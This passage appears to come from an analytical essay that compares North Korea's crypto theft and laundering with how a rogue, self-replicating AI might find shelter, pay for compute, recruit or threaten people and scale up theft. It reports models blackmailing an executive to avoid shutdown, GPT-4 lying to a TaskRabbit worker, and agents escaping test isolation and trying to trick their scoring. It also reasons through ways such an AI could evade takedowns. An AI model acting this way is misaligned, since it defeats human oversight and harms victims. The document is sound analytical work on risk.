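China is usually said to tolerate North Korea because it is a buffer state between China and South Korea, where American troops are stationed. North Korea's collapse could also send refugees across the Chinese border. China therefore has reason to keep its neighbour solvent, and trade between them returned to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

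Russia wants help with its war in Ukraine. According to Security Council Report (2026), several Council members linked Russia's veto to its alleged purchases of North Korean arms. In his New Year message to Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un spoke of sharing "blood, life and death" in Ukraine. Russia and China are also rivals of the United States and gain little by enforcing sanctions for it. Private firms benefit too. One team of North Korean IT workers lived in the dormitory of a Chinese clothing factory, and a North Korean labourer in Russia earns only about $7,500 a year.

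China, North Korea's most important host, probably tolerates it mainly as a buffer, and that motive cannot extend to an AI. An AI does not separate any country from American troops, and deleting one would not cause refugees to flee.

The other motives for tolerating North Korea could also apply to an outlaw AI. The AI might supply a state with stolen documents or software for hacking an enemy's networks, much as North Korea supplies Russia with arms. It could also pay in cryptocurrency. A government hostile to Washington might not mind if the victims were American companies.

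### Why a government might refuse

A state takes less risk in sheltering a thief that has good reason not to rob it. North Korea depends on China for most of its trade, so robbing Chinese banks would be reckless. China also knows where to find Kim Jong Un if it wants to retaliate. An AI with copies in several countries might have much less to lose by robbing its host, whose banks would be convenient targets.

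A government that wants an AI hacker could run one that follows orders. Anyone can download fairly capable models, and North Korea's hackers already use AI. According to the MSMT, the TraderTraitor group has obtained accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek. A host would have reason to put up with a rogue AI's disobedience only if the AI were much more capable than anything the host could run itself, and that would also make it harder to control.

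Governments have at least begun to discuss the danger. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help if an AI escaped from an American company and turned up in a Chinese data centre, since each government would know whom to call. But a warning doesn't oblige the other government to act. China already had the names and account numbers of North Korea's helpers, so a lack of information doesn't seem to have been the obstacle to acting against them.

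### Why one might shelter it anyway

A government could protect an AI without deciding to, by failing to investigate it, particularly if all the damage was abroad and a local company was earning rent from the machines it ran on. Officials might also welcome an AI because they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could switch it off whenever they liked.

Ånestrand's (2025) *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, which branches off from other writers' *AI 2027* scenario, imagines how governments might respond to a large population of rogue AIs. Governments soon set up teams to hunt the AIs, but can't remove them all without closing most data centres. American AIs help US allies with the hunt, and Chinese AIs help China's partners. By early 2027 many countries have made it a crime to pay or assist a rogue AI, while some "simply embrace the enhanced labor force". Cloud companies must check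 their customers thoroughly, and they object because rogue AIs are profitable customers.

States are also responsible for some of the AIs in the story. About a fifth of the population in November 2026 are cyberwarfare agents that start with state resources and raise part of their own funds. The United States and China cooperate only after a far more capable AI escapes. They jointly build an AI to counter it and introduce hardware meant to deny computing power to rogue AIs.

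These are a writer's assumptions, not evidence of what governments would do. Ånestrand also uses "rogue" more broadly than this comparison does, to include AIs that send their earnings to the people who launched them. The story has 100,000 rogue copies at large by November 2026, and nobody has publicly reported anything like that. Still, the split between countries that ban the AIs and countries that employ them is plausible, because countries have split over North Korea's workers in much the same way.

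Even governments that want to punish North Korea don't always agree on what it has done. On 31 October 2026, the FBI blamed it for the Binance theft. That evening, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea" (Yeni Şafak, *FBI: North Korea stole $6B in crypto from Binance*, 2026). Earlier that week, his government had joined ten others and the European Union in calling for continued enforcement of the sanctions. Pyongyang dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

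If a US president can doubt his own investigators about a country they have watched for years, a reluctant host could easily doubt a claim that an AI was behind a theft. Investigators would have to rule out both an ordinary gang and a state using an AI as a tool. The host could ask for more proof, and no Security Council resolution would require it to act against a rogue AI in the meantime.

### An offer from a sanctioned state

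A sanctioned state might offer a rogue AI electricity, chips and a building that foreign police can't enter, in return for a share of the money the AI raises. North Korea might make such an offer, since it has little to fear from further sanctions. But it is short of electricity and can't legally buy advanced chips, so it could house only a modest number of copies of the AI.

The invented figures from the earlier example suggest how much of its income the AI might give a state. If the authorities remove 10% of the copies every week, each copy costs $1,300 a week, including replacements. If each copy also earns $3,000 a week, the AI would keep $1,700 of that on rented machines. The AI would gain from a deal in which the state covered all its costs and protected it from takedowns, as long as the state took less than $1,300 per copy a week, or about 43% of the income.

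North Korea takes about twice that share from its labourers abroad, who can't easily refuse because officials closely control their movements and contacts. An AI with no copies outside the country would be in much the same position. If the state took 85%, the AI would keep $450 per copy each week, and it couldn't go to court if the state then took the rest. So how much the AI kept would depend largely on whether it could leave.

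This also affects whether the AI would still be raising funds independently. If the state held the wallet keys, chose the targets and could switch off every copy, the AI would no longer be rogue in the sense used here and would be part of North Korea's hacking programme. Its thefts would count towards North Korea's total, and it could spend only what the state allowed.

If the AI kept other copies and some of its keys abroad, it would still be independent. But the state would then be sheltering an AI it couldn't stop, and would have all the same reasons to refuse as other governments.

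The state could try to keep the AI from leaving by restricting its internet connection, but the AI can't steal without one. The weights of a large model could fit in one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit line. Human operators could inspect the traffic or type in the AI's commands themselves. That would make escape harder, but it would also remove much of the speed that made the AI worth hosting.

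The worrying case is a government that wrongly believes it controls every copy of the AI. It might protect the AI for years while the AI secretly spent part of the proceeds on machines elsewhere. A government used to controlling its own hackers might be especially prone to this mistake, but nobody has any evidence on how likely it is.

An AI probably has a better chance of finding shelter through weak enforcement, which requires no deal with anyone in power. It would need only a hosting company that asked few questions and a regulator whose orders had little effect. But that shelter may not last once large sums pass through it. About a year after foreign governments first complained to Cambodia about Huione Pay, the United States cut the company's parent group off from the American financial system.

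## Who would turn an AI's cryptocurrency into things it can use?

The American ban did not end Huione Pay's business. During 2025 a company called H-Pay took over its headquarters, several of its branches and at least some of its customers, according to FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026). In that document FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, proposed extending the ban to H-Pay. Such businesses have steady customers because cryptocurrency thieves want to buy things from sellers who mostly expect ordinary money.

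### How North Korea spends its coins

North Korea wants fuel, machine parts and foreign currency. It can sometimes avoid converting its cryptocurrency into cash, since it uses cryptocurrency to trade raw materials and weapons, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. But a firm that makes pumps or ships diesel usually wants dollars or yuan from a company with a legitimate-sounding name. North Korea therefore relies heavily on brokers in China, known as over-the-counter traders, to convert its cryptocurrency, according to the sanctions monitoring team's findings reported by WorldECR (2025).

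American prosecutors described one such arrangement in April 2023, when they charged Sim Hyon Sop, a China-based representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. The Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged for Role in Two Crypto Laundering Conspiracies* sets out the alleged steps. Hackers sent part of what they stole to an address that Sim and his traders used. Sim passed payment instructions to Chen, a trader whom prosecutors know only by the online name "live:jammychen0150". Chen recruited Wu Huihui, in Jinan, China, and Cheng Hung Man, in Hong Kong. Those two found Hong Kong front companies and arranged dollar payments for goods that North Korea wanted.

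The goods included tobacco and communications equipment, according to News Sniffer's *U.S. Indicts Four Men in Scheme to Launder Cryptocurrency for North Korea*. Buying these fairly ordinary goods took a banker, three traders and some sham companies. The arrangement kept North Korea's name off the payments, but each extra person could steal, talk or get arrested.

Wu doesn't seem to have been a big operator. Prosecutors separately accused him of trading without a licence for American customers, in more than 1,500 trades worth a little over $800,000, or about $530 each. The case is useful evidence of what brokers do, but less useful on their fees, because the Justice Department's announcement gives no figure for what he or Cheng charged North Korea.

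The Treasury sanctioned Sim, Wu and Cheng on the day the charges became public. Wu and Cheng were reportedly still converting stolen coins six months later, according to 38 North's *A Focus On "Cashing Out"* (2026). The authorities had more success with the money, freezing and seizing over $7.74 million linked to a second scheme, in which Sim laundered the pay of North Korean IT workers (Department of Justice, *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint*).

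### Huione's other customers

Huione was a much larger business than Sim's network. It ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace, Haowang Guarantee, where other merchants offered laundering services. In FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025), the Treasury traced at least $37.6 million from North Korean thefts to the group. About $35 million of that was stolen from the Japanese exchange DMM in May 2024 and reached Huione in July.

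The group received at least $4 billion of criminal money between August 2021 and January 2025, and the Treasury could trace just under 1% of it to North Korea. Much of the group's criminal business came from South-East Asian gangs that run online investment scams. North Korea was a small customer of a laundering service that would have existed without it, so it didn't have to build the service or keep it solvent. An AI might be a small customer too.

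But North Korea also had personal contacts at Huione Pay. FinCEN describes a North Korean with close ties to the country's main intelligence agency who was friendly with several of the company's officials and regularly met at least one of them in person. In late 2023 he worked with them to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money and send it to an associate. The Treasury believes senior managers knew who he worked for.

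It is hard to tell how much this friendship mattered. The coins he personally transferred to the official were worth only tens of thousands of dollars, a tiny part of the $37.6 million. He may also have arranged the larger flows, or they may not have needed an introduction. The Treasury mostly can't see what happened to North Korea's coins once they reached Huione, but infers that the group probably exchanged them for ordinary money.

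Huione's customers also risked losing access to their deposits. According to FinCEN, in December 2025, after a rush of withdrawals, a note to depositors in Chinese about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan" appeared on the door of H-Pay's headquarters. A thief with money on deposit there could hardly complain to a regulator. North Korea could at least send someone to demand its money in person, while a rogue AI would have to find a person willing to go on its behalf.

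### What an AI would have to buy

An AI would need fewer kinds of goods than North Korea because it doesn't need food or missile parts. Its main need is compute, which companies rent out over the internet. Some of them accept cryptocurrency, so an AI could pay for a modest amount of compute without a broker.

Software that makes its own payments is also becoming more common. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, by Bill Marino and Ari Juels, describes x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge AI agents in stablecoins, and another standard that Google introduced with a group of payment companies. A seller who receives a stablecoin payment from an AI agent may see nothing odd in it, but the stablecoin's issuer could still freeze the coins.

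The sums needed to rent chips can be small at first. Segerie (2024) used a round price of $1 an hour per chip in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate. In a LessWrong exchange about the same scenario, one participant said they had just rented three machines, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, without any identity check. At Segerie's price, those 24 chips would cost about $4,000 a week. A moderately successful fraudster could afford them even at three times that price.

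Another estimate in the exchange was for a very large model, whose weights take up about 10 terabytes. It could probably process around 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second if it were spread over 20 eight-chip machines with an ordinary data-centre connection between them. At $1 per chip-hour, the 160 chips would cost about $27,000 a week. If each copy used 50 tokens a second, 300 copies could share the machines for about $90 each a week. Running many copies of a large model may be cheap per copy, but the AI couldn't start by renting just one machine.

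These amounts are tiny compared with North Korea's thefts. North Korea's average theft, excluding the five largest, was about $39 million, which would pay the $27,000 weekly rent for nearly 28 years. An AI that can rent only in small quantities would have little use for billions of dollars, because it could spend only a small fraction of the money before running out of willing sellers.

To spend much more, the AI would probably need its own hardware or a long contract with a data centre. An eight-chip H100 machine can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need roughly 10 megawatts, plus cooling. Someone has to sign for the building, negotiate with the electricity company, unpack the machines and replace the parts that fail. Most of these people want ordinary money, so the AI, like North Korea, would have to convert its cryptocurrency to pay them.

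### Could governments stop it from paying for compute?

In a post, Segerie worried that an AI able to earn enough to keep itself running could spread until nobody could get rid of it. One commenter replied that AIs spending a lot of money would somehow have to fool the police and everyone else who might look at them (Segerie).

In the LessWrong exchange that year, one participant argued that a larger population of AIs would be easier to detect. They said the crimes that brought in the money might be hard to stop, but the AIs' payments for compute would be "relatively easy to stop".

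The reply was that the world is full of untracked chips, in both data centres and gaming computers. If AIs could recruit people to buy hardware and set up companies for them, governments would have to go to extreme lengths to keep the AIs from getting chips. Some countries would probably keep looser rules even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated gaming chips. The person making this case also thought that an AI could split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells, like an insurgency, so that finding one would not expose the others.

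But the same person conceded that the world could probably shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would get worse over time as companies handled newer and better chips with more care. The claim was only that AIs of roughly human ability would be hard to eliminate completely, not that they would control 5% of the world's AI chips, or enough to compete with a well-funded company.

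With that concession, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. One can believe that governments could stop an AI from buying a large data centre but not from renting 24 chips. An AI's survival may depend on small purchases, but it can use large sums of money only if it can make big ones, and even the more pessimistic participant expected governments to be fairly good at preventing those.

Humanity might not try to hunt down all autonomous AIs. Another commenter on Segerie's post put the chance of such a very cautious response at only around 60% (Segerie).

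American policy has moved both towards and away from tighter control since then. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. In January 2025 it issued a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced AI chips, and in May, under a new administration, it announced that it would withdraw the system. In January 2026 it allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, on conditions that included checks on who could use the chips remotely.

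Chip export controls mainly concern foreign buyers, especially in China. They might catch an AI by accident if its front company tried to ship chips to a restricted country. An American company buying chips for an American warehouse needs no export licence, whoever is providing the money. A rule aimed at rogue AIs would have to cover domestic customers too, which would be a bigger burden on sellers.

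Chip smuggling gives some idea of what human helpers can achieve against a rule that governments do enforce. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If that is even roughly right, it is too optimistic to call purchases of this size "relatively easy to stop". But the smugglers sold to companies that had staff, warehouses and their own reasons to keep quiet. An AI would have to find or create such companies, and would attract police attention as soon as investigators learned it was the customer.

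### Why a broker might take an AI as a client

Brokers work for fees, and many ask little about the client. Haowang Guarantee told its users that it "does not participate in nor understand the specific business of the customer", according to FinCEN. Huione admitted in 2024 that its ability to check customers' identities was seriously insufficient. A business like that might serve an AI for years without knowing that its customer was an AI.

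Chen's case also suggests that a person can do much of this work online. Prosecutors accuse Chen of recruiting two traders and handling payments for a sanctioned state, and they could identify Chen only by a chat account. Sim may have known Chen well, and nobody has suggested that Chen was an AI. But if investigators with access to the records can't identify the person behind an account, the traders dealing with that account may not be able to either.

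Even a broker who guessed that the client was an AI might not care. A broker who launders money for scammers and North Korean spies already risks prison for a fee, and an AI's money would look much the same on the ledger. The broker might worry more if governments pursued rogue AIs harder than scammers. But Wu and Cheng apparently kept converting coins after the United States sanctioned them by name, so public attention does not always deter brokers.

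Brokers also have spare capacity, at least for an AI that is just starting. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that Haowang Guarantee had handled at least $49 billion in cryptocurrency since 2021, so an AI converting $1 million a month would be a very minor client.

### Why the broker might keep the money

The AI's harder problem is making sure it gets anything in return. It sends coins and waits for the broker to pay someone in dollars. If the broker keeps everything, the AI can't reverse the transfer, sue him or send someone to collect the money.

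Repeat business can keep a broker honest. Suppose that he charges a fraction $f$ of each deal as his fee, and that after every deal he sees a probability $\delta$ of another deal of the same size. If he is honest, he expects to earn $f + f\delta + f\delta^2 + \dots = f/(1-\delta)$ deals' worth of money. If he cheats at once, he gets the whole of one deal and loses the client. Honesty pays when

$$f \ge 1 - \delta$$

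An unreliable client has to pay the broker more because another deal is less likely. A 5% fee is enough if the chance of another deal is 95%, but the client has to offer 20% if the chance is 80%. These figures are not estimates of real fees, and they leave out the broker's costs and his risk of arrest.

A client who can punish a broker for cheating can pay a lower fee. If cheating would cost the broker a fraction $c$ of the deal in lost business or other harm, the condition becomes $f \ge (1-\delta)(1-c)$. With an 80% chance of another deal and a punishment worth half the deal, the fee can fall from 20% to 10%. North Korea has an intelligence service, long relationships with some brokers and a reputation that would make most people hesitate to rob it. An AI could perhaps publish evidence that a broker had cheated it, and other clients could see the transfer on the public ledger, but so could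 the police.

The AI's short life expectancy also worsens the terms it can get from a broker. In the earlier invented example, the authorities removed 10% of its copies every week. If each copy dealt with its own broker once a week, the broker would see at most a 90% chance of another deal and would want a cut of at least 10%. Copies that acted as one lasting client could get better terms.

The AI could also split the work into small deals. With 50 deals a week instead of one, the same weekly risk leaves a 99.8% chance that the next deal will happen, and a fee of about 0.2% would be enough to deter cheating. This works well for rent, wages and electricity, which the AI can pay a little at a time, but not for a building or a shipment of chips, because someone has to hold a large sum all at once.

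A smart contract can hold a payment until a condition is met, and Marino and Juels point out that such contracts support exchange between parties who don't trust each other. But the contract runs on the blockchain and has access only to what is recorded there. It can't confirm that a broker has paid a landlord in Phnom Penh without an outside source of information, which both parties then have to trust. Haowang Guarantee would be a poor choice for that role, since it stated in its own terms that it could not verify or guarantee the movement of money or goods.

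An AI might also be unusually easy to rob. Marino and Juels mention an agent called AIxbt that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether after he fed it false commands, and another agent that tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A more capable AI would presumably make fewer such mistakes. But human brokers would have many chances to look for a trick that still worked, and might then use it on other copies of the AI.

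### Hiring people and threatening them

North Korea's experience suggests that recruiting strangers by message isn't very difficult. Christina Chapman, who kept the laptops running in Arizona, got involved in the scheme after a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. She worked with it for about three years. An AI could write that message as easily as a person in Pyongyang.

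The best-known test of an AI doing something similar appears in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, gave the model a task that required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped. A researcher carried out the model's steps on the website, so the test is better evidence that the model could tell a useful lie than that it could manage workers.

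It was also a very small favour, and a person who solves a puzzle for a few dollars has no reason to ask who wants it solved. If an AI asks someone to rent a warehouse or register a company, that person has more to lose, will probably want to speak to the employer, and may become suspicious after seeing something in the news. Faking the employer's voice and face may no longer be a serious obstacle for an AI, since North Korean thieves already use faked video calls, but a request to meet in person still would be.

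An AI might also threaten people into helping it. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company, where each model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had designed the test so that the models had almost no other way to avoid being shut down, and no real person received a threat.

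The experiment shows that some models of that period were willing to blackmail, but not whether the blackmail would have worked. An AI could threaten thousands of people with little effort and would need only a few to give in. But a blackmailed accountant is a poor long-term employee because he has a strong reason to go to the police. He also knows that someone is threatening him, while a contented employee of a fake company doesn't know that anyone is hiding behind it.

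### Passing for a customer

An AI has to buy under a name anything it can't buy anonymously, which usually means passing an identity check. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published the main evidence on this in 2025. Its RepliBench test set breaks self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families, from getting money and compute to staying on a machine once installed. The institute tested five models, which could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks.

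The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 task families. That score counts a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts were independent, a 6.7% success rate on each would give a 50% chance of passing. The measure is especially generous for identity checks, because a real company might notice the failed attempts.

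Models have improved since then. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that success on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. That figure covers many kinds of task, so models may have improved faster or more slowly at passing identity checks. The institute still doubted that models could carry out the whole sequence in the real world without anyone noticing. Newer models have since overtaken the ones behind both results, so it would be unwise to assume that models will remain weak at passing identity checks.

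Identity checks may matter little, because they are designed to catch people who pretend to be someone else. North Korea has used bank accounts in the names of real Chinese citizens, and a person who opens an account in his own name passes without faking his identity. An AI that could hire such people would not need to be good at forgery, but it would depend on them.

### The name on the lease

A person who buys chips for an AI and keeps them in a building he rents has more power over the AI than a broker does. The AI can't own property, so the contracts are in his name, and he can sell the machines or unplug them.

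The same reasoning as for the broker gives a rough estimate of what an AI might have to pay someone to look after its chips rather than sell them. Suppose he could sell the chips for $1 million. If he thinks there is a 1% chance each week that the job will end, he needs about $10,000 a week before keeping the job is worth more to him than selling the chips. If the chance is 10%, he needs about $100,000 a week. At 1%, the AI would pay him more than half the value of the chips every year, on top of the electricity.

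Ordinary companies don't pay caretakers extra to keep them from selling the machines, because a caretaker who sold them could expect a lawsuit and a visit from the police. The same fear can deter the AI's caretaker as long as he thinks he works for an ordinary company. A modest salary may then be enough, even though the AI can't use the courts.

The AI's hardware is safe partly because the people who work at its sites don't know their employer is an AI. Each new site adds people who could find out. Anyone who does will realize that his employer can't sue him or report a theft, and what he knows would probably persuade a prosecutor not to charge him for taking the job.

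## Would thousands of AI copies steal more than thousands of hackers?

An AI would have to recruit brokers and caretakers one at a time, but it could make hackers by copying itself. A new copy needs no training, since its weights already contain everything the model has learned. It needs no pay or sleep, and thousands of copies can work on thousands of victims at once. If a shortage of skilled people limits North Korea's thefts, an AI with enough chips should be able to steal much more.

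### How many hackers North Korea has

South Korea's military Cyber Operations Command told parliament in October 2024 that it estimated North Korea had about 8,400 hackers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). An earlier estimate, from a US Army manual described in NK News' *More than 6,000 hackers are working for North Korea worldwide, report says*, was more than 6,000 working abroad. North Korea enlarged its main hacking agency in 2025, and officials proposed strengthening it again in July 2026, according to IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025*. No newer headcount seems to be public.

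Many of the 8,400 hackers probably never steal any cryptocurrency. The command was describing more than 10,000 attacks on South Korea that year, which increasingly targeted its military and defence sector. If all 8,400 hackers had been thieves, the roughly $2 billion that North Korea stole in 2025 would come to about $240,000 each. The real figure per thief must be higher, but nobody outside the country knows by how much.

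At the LessWrong estimate of about $90 a week for each copy, 8,400 copies would need 4,480 rented chips and cost about $39 million a year, or 2% of that $2 billion. Perhaps a third as many would be enough, since copies work 168 hours a week. An AI would still have to find someone willing to rent it the chips, and each copy would have to be as good at stealing as a North Korean hacker.

### What groups of agents have done so far

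In July 2026 about 700 AI agents organised a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person asking them to. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200, including those 700, had found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the episode for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

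Having many agents clearly helped. They shared what they discovered, and one of them handed out work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results would be useful to the rest, which few members of a criminal gang would do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But the agents also duplicated one another's work, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict, so 700 agents presumably achieved much less than 700 times as much as one.

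Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents weren't trying to make money, and they didn't have to pay for computers because they were running on OpenAI's.

People were in charge of the other well-known case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation it detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The group had persuaded Anthropic's model Claude that it was doing defensive security work. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, which targeted about 30 organisations, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The Miami Herald's *Hackers armed with AI stoke fears for $130 billion crypto sector* quotes Anthropic as saying that the attackers "succeeded in a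 small number of cases". The attackers wanted information, so this campaign doesn't show how well an AI would steal money either.

### Tests on contracts that hold money

Smart contracts allow a more direct test, because their code is public and many of them hold other people's coins. Researchers can also measure how much an attack would steal without taking anyone's coins, by running it on a private copy of the blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) explains that a blockchain that starts from the same state and receives the same transactions always gives the same result. An attack that works on the copy should therefore have worked on the real blockchain at the moment it was copied.

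Xiao, Killian and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in December 2025, collected 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave an AI agent each contract's code, a simulated blockchain and an hour to make a profit. To reduce the chance that a model had read about the theft, they separately scored contracts exploited after the model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 such contracts and took a simulated $3.7 million.

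Models improved quickly after that. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 contracts that attackers had robbed since the start of 2026. With eight tries at each, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best model. Simulated revenue had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That pace can't last on a fixed set of contracts, because a model that has broken into all of them can improve its score only by taking more from each.

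Every contract in those tests had a flaw that somebody had already found and used. A thief has to find the flaw first, so Xiao and colleagues also had two models check 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, each for a token with at least $1,000 available to trade against it. Both models found the same two flaws, together worth $3,694. Running OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218.

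More copies would have finished the search sooner and might have found another flaw or two, but the money in the contracts would still have limited how much they could steal. Xiao and colleagues found that revenue depended mostly on how much a contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated the attack was. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the value in their test on recent thefts. The AI also had competition. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from one of the two new flaws, and a real thief exploited the other flaw four days after the AI found it.

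Researchers disagree about whether detecting flaws or exploiting them is harder for an AI. In EVMbench, a set of about 120 flaws that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, the best model exploited 72% of the flaws, but the best detection score was only 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Two engineers at the venture capital firm a16z got the opposite result: their AI always found the flaw but couldn't fully work out a profitable attack, Miami Herald reported. It had learned from past hacks, which may have made the flaws easier to find. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a later and larger test, built from 541 real incidents on nine blockchains. It covers finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and it grades attacks by the money they would have taken.

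None of this measures the kind of theft that has made North Korea most of its money. Xiao and colleagues left out cases in which thieves deceived people or stole private keys, because their agent couldn't have carried those out.

### More thefts, less money

Attackers carried out 207 crypto thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 in the first half of 2025, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). Yet the total they stole fell from about $2.3 billion to $972 million. This suggests that labour is not the main limit on theft, because if it were, more attacks should normally have brought in more money.

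Most of the extra attacks were on smart contracts, which were the target in 125 of the 207 incidents. The median theft was only about $219,000. Attacks on the systems, passwords and signing keys that control the coins were about 15% of incidents but 76% of losses. That is roughly 31 thefts averaging $24 million each, while the other 176 or so averaged about $1.3 million. Unchained (2026) reported that the security firm Blockaid, which counted 212 incidents, found that the four largest accounted for 64% of losses.

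If an AI had carried out every theft in TRM's count except the attacks on systems and keys, it would have taken about $233 million in six months. North Korea is thought to have taken more than that from one trading platform, Drift, on 1 April.

A better hacker could steal more than that sum by finding flaws that everyone else has missed. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) says that smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion. But the people who run them can search for flaws with the same models, and each theft leaves less to steal. An AI might therefore steal a great deal from smart contracts in one year and much less in later years.

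More copies could also help with the big thefts, simply by making more attempts. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Counting the successful attack as the 58th gives a very rough success rate of 1 in 58. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

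$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of robbing Binance is about 63% with 58 attempts and about 87% with 116, so doubling the labour raises it by a little over a third. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and an exchange should recognise a trick it has seen many times. The copies would do better to spread their attempts over many exchanges, although few hold billions of dollars.

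### How far many small thefts would go

North Korea has already tried a version of mass theft with AI. In *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins (2026) describes a group he calls HexagonalRodent and attributes to North Korea with high confidence. The group offers cryptocurrency developers fake jobs and sends them a coding test containing hidden malware. Members used ChatGPT and the AI coding tool Cursor, had AI write some of their malware, and put AI-generated portraits of the management on the websites of invented companies.

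The group accidentally exposed its own database, which listed 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected machines. Wallets that the group collected in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The database also contained 31 campaign codes, divided among six teams. If each code belongs to one person, the wallets collected in those three months held up to about $390,000 per person.

The table compares this campaign and some other thefts with the $6.36 billion taken from Binance.

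| Theft | Amount | Number needed to match Binance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's search of 2,849 new contracts (simulated) | $3,694 | about 1.7 million |
| Median theft, first half of 2026 | $219,000 | about 29,000 |
| HexagonalRodent over three months | up to $12 million | 530 |
| Drift | $285 million | about 22 |

An AI could probably supply the labour for 530 such campaigns, which would need the equivalent of about 4,100 operators over a year. Finding victims would be harder. The campaigns would have to infect more than 1.4 million developers' machines, and there may not be that many developers with wallets worth robbing. News of such scams also spreads. Some of HexagonalRodent's intended victims asked an AI to check the coding test, found the hidden software and publicly exposed the fake recruiters.

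Binance is an extreme comparison, though. Without it, North Korea's thefts in 2026 came to roughly $1 billion by late October. Matching that would take about 83 campaigns at $12 million each. Spread over a year, they would need around 650 operators and 226,000 infected machines. That looks much less absurd for an AI with many copies, if the $12 million estimate is right.

The $12 million is probably too high, because it counts what the wallets held, and Hutchins could not establish how much the group took. Many of the wallets were protected by a separate hardware device, so a thief in control of the computer couldn't easily empty them. Hutchins could confirm only that money from at least 13 wallets had reached an address known to belong to North Korea. If the group got a tenth of the $12 million, even the $1 billion would take more than 800 campaigns and over 2 million machines.

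### Six months of meetings

The Drift theft needed people who could meet their targets in person, which AI copies can't do. Around autumn 2025, people claiming to represent a trading firm approached Drift's contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference, according to The Hacker News (2026). They kept meeting the contributors at conferences in several countries over six months. BeInCrypto's *Drift Protocol’s $285 Million Heist Started With a Handshake* reports that the group also deposited $1 million. It eventually tricked employees into authorising the transactions used to rob the platform.

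It's hard to tell how much the in-person meetings contributed to the Drift theft. Drift blames a North Korean group known as UNC4736. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* notes that investigators had linked the same group to the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in 2024. In that case, the thieves posed as a known contact and sent a malicious file through a messaging service. The Drift theft brought in nearly six times as much, but two cases aren't enough to show that the meetings were the reason. The Binance thieves, who took far more than either, got in through fake job interviews and apparently didn't have to meet anyone in person.

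North Korea didn't send its own people to the conferences either. Drift says those who turned up "were not North Korean nationals", so the hackers seem to have relied on intermediaries. An AI could try to use intermediaries in two ways.

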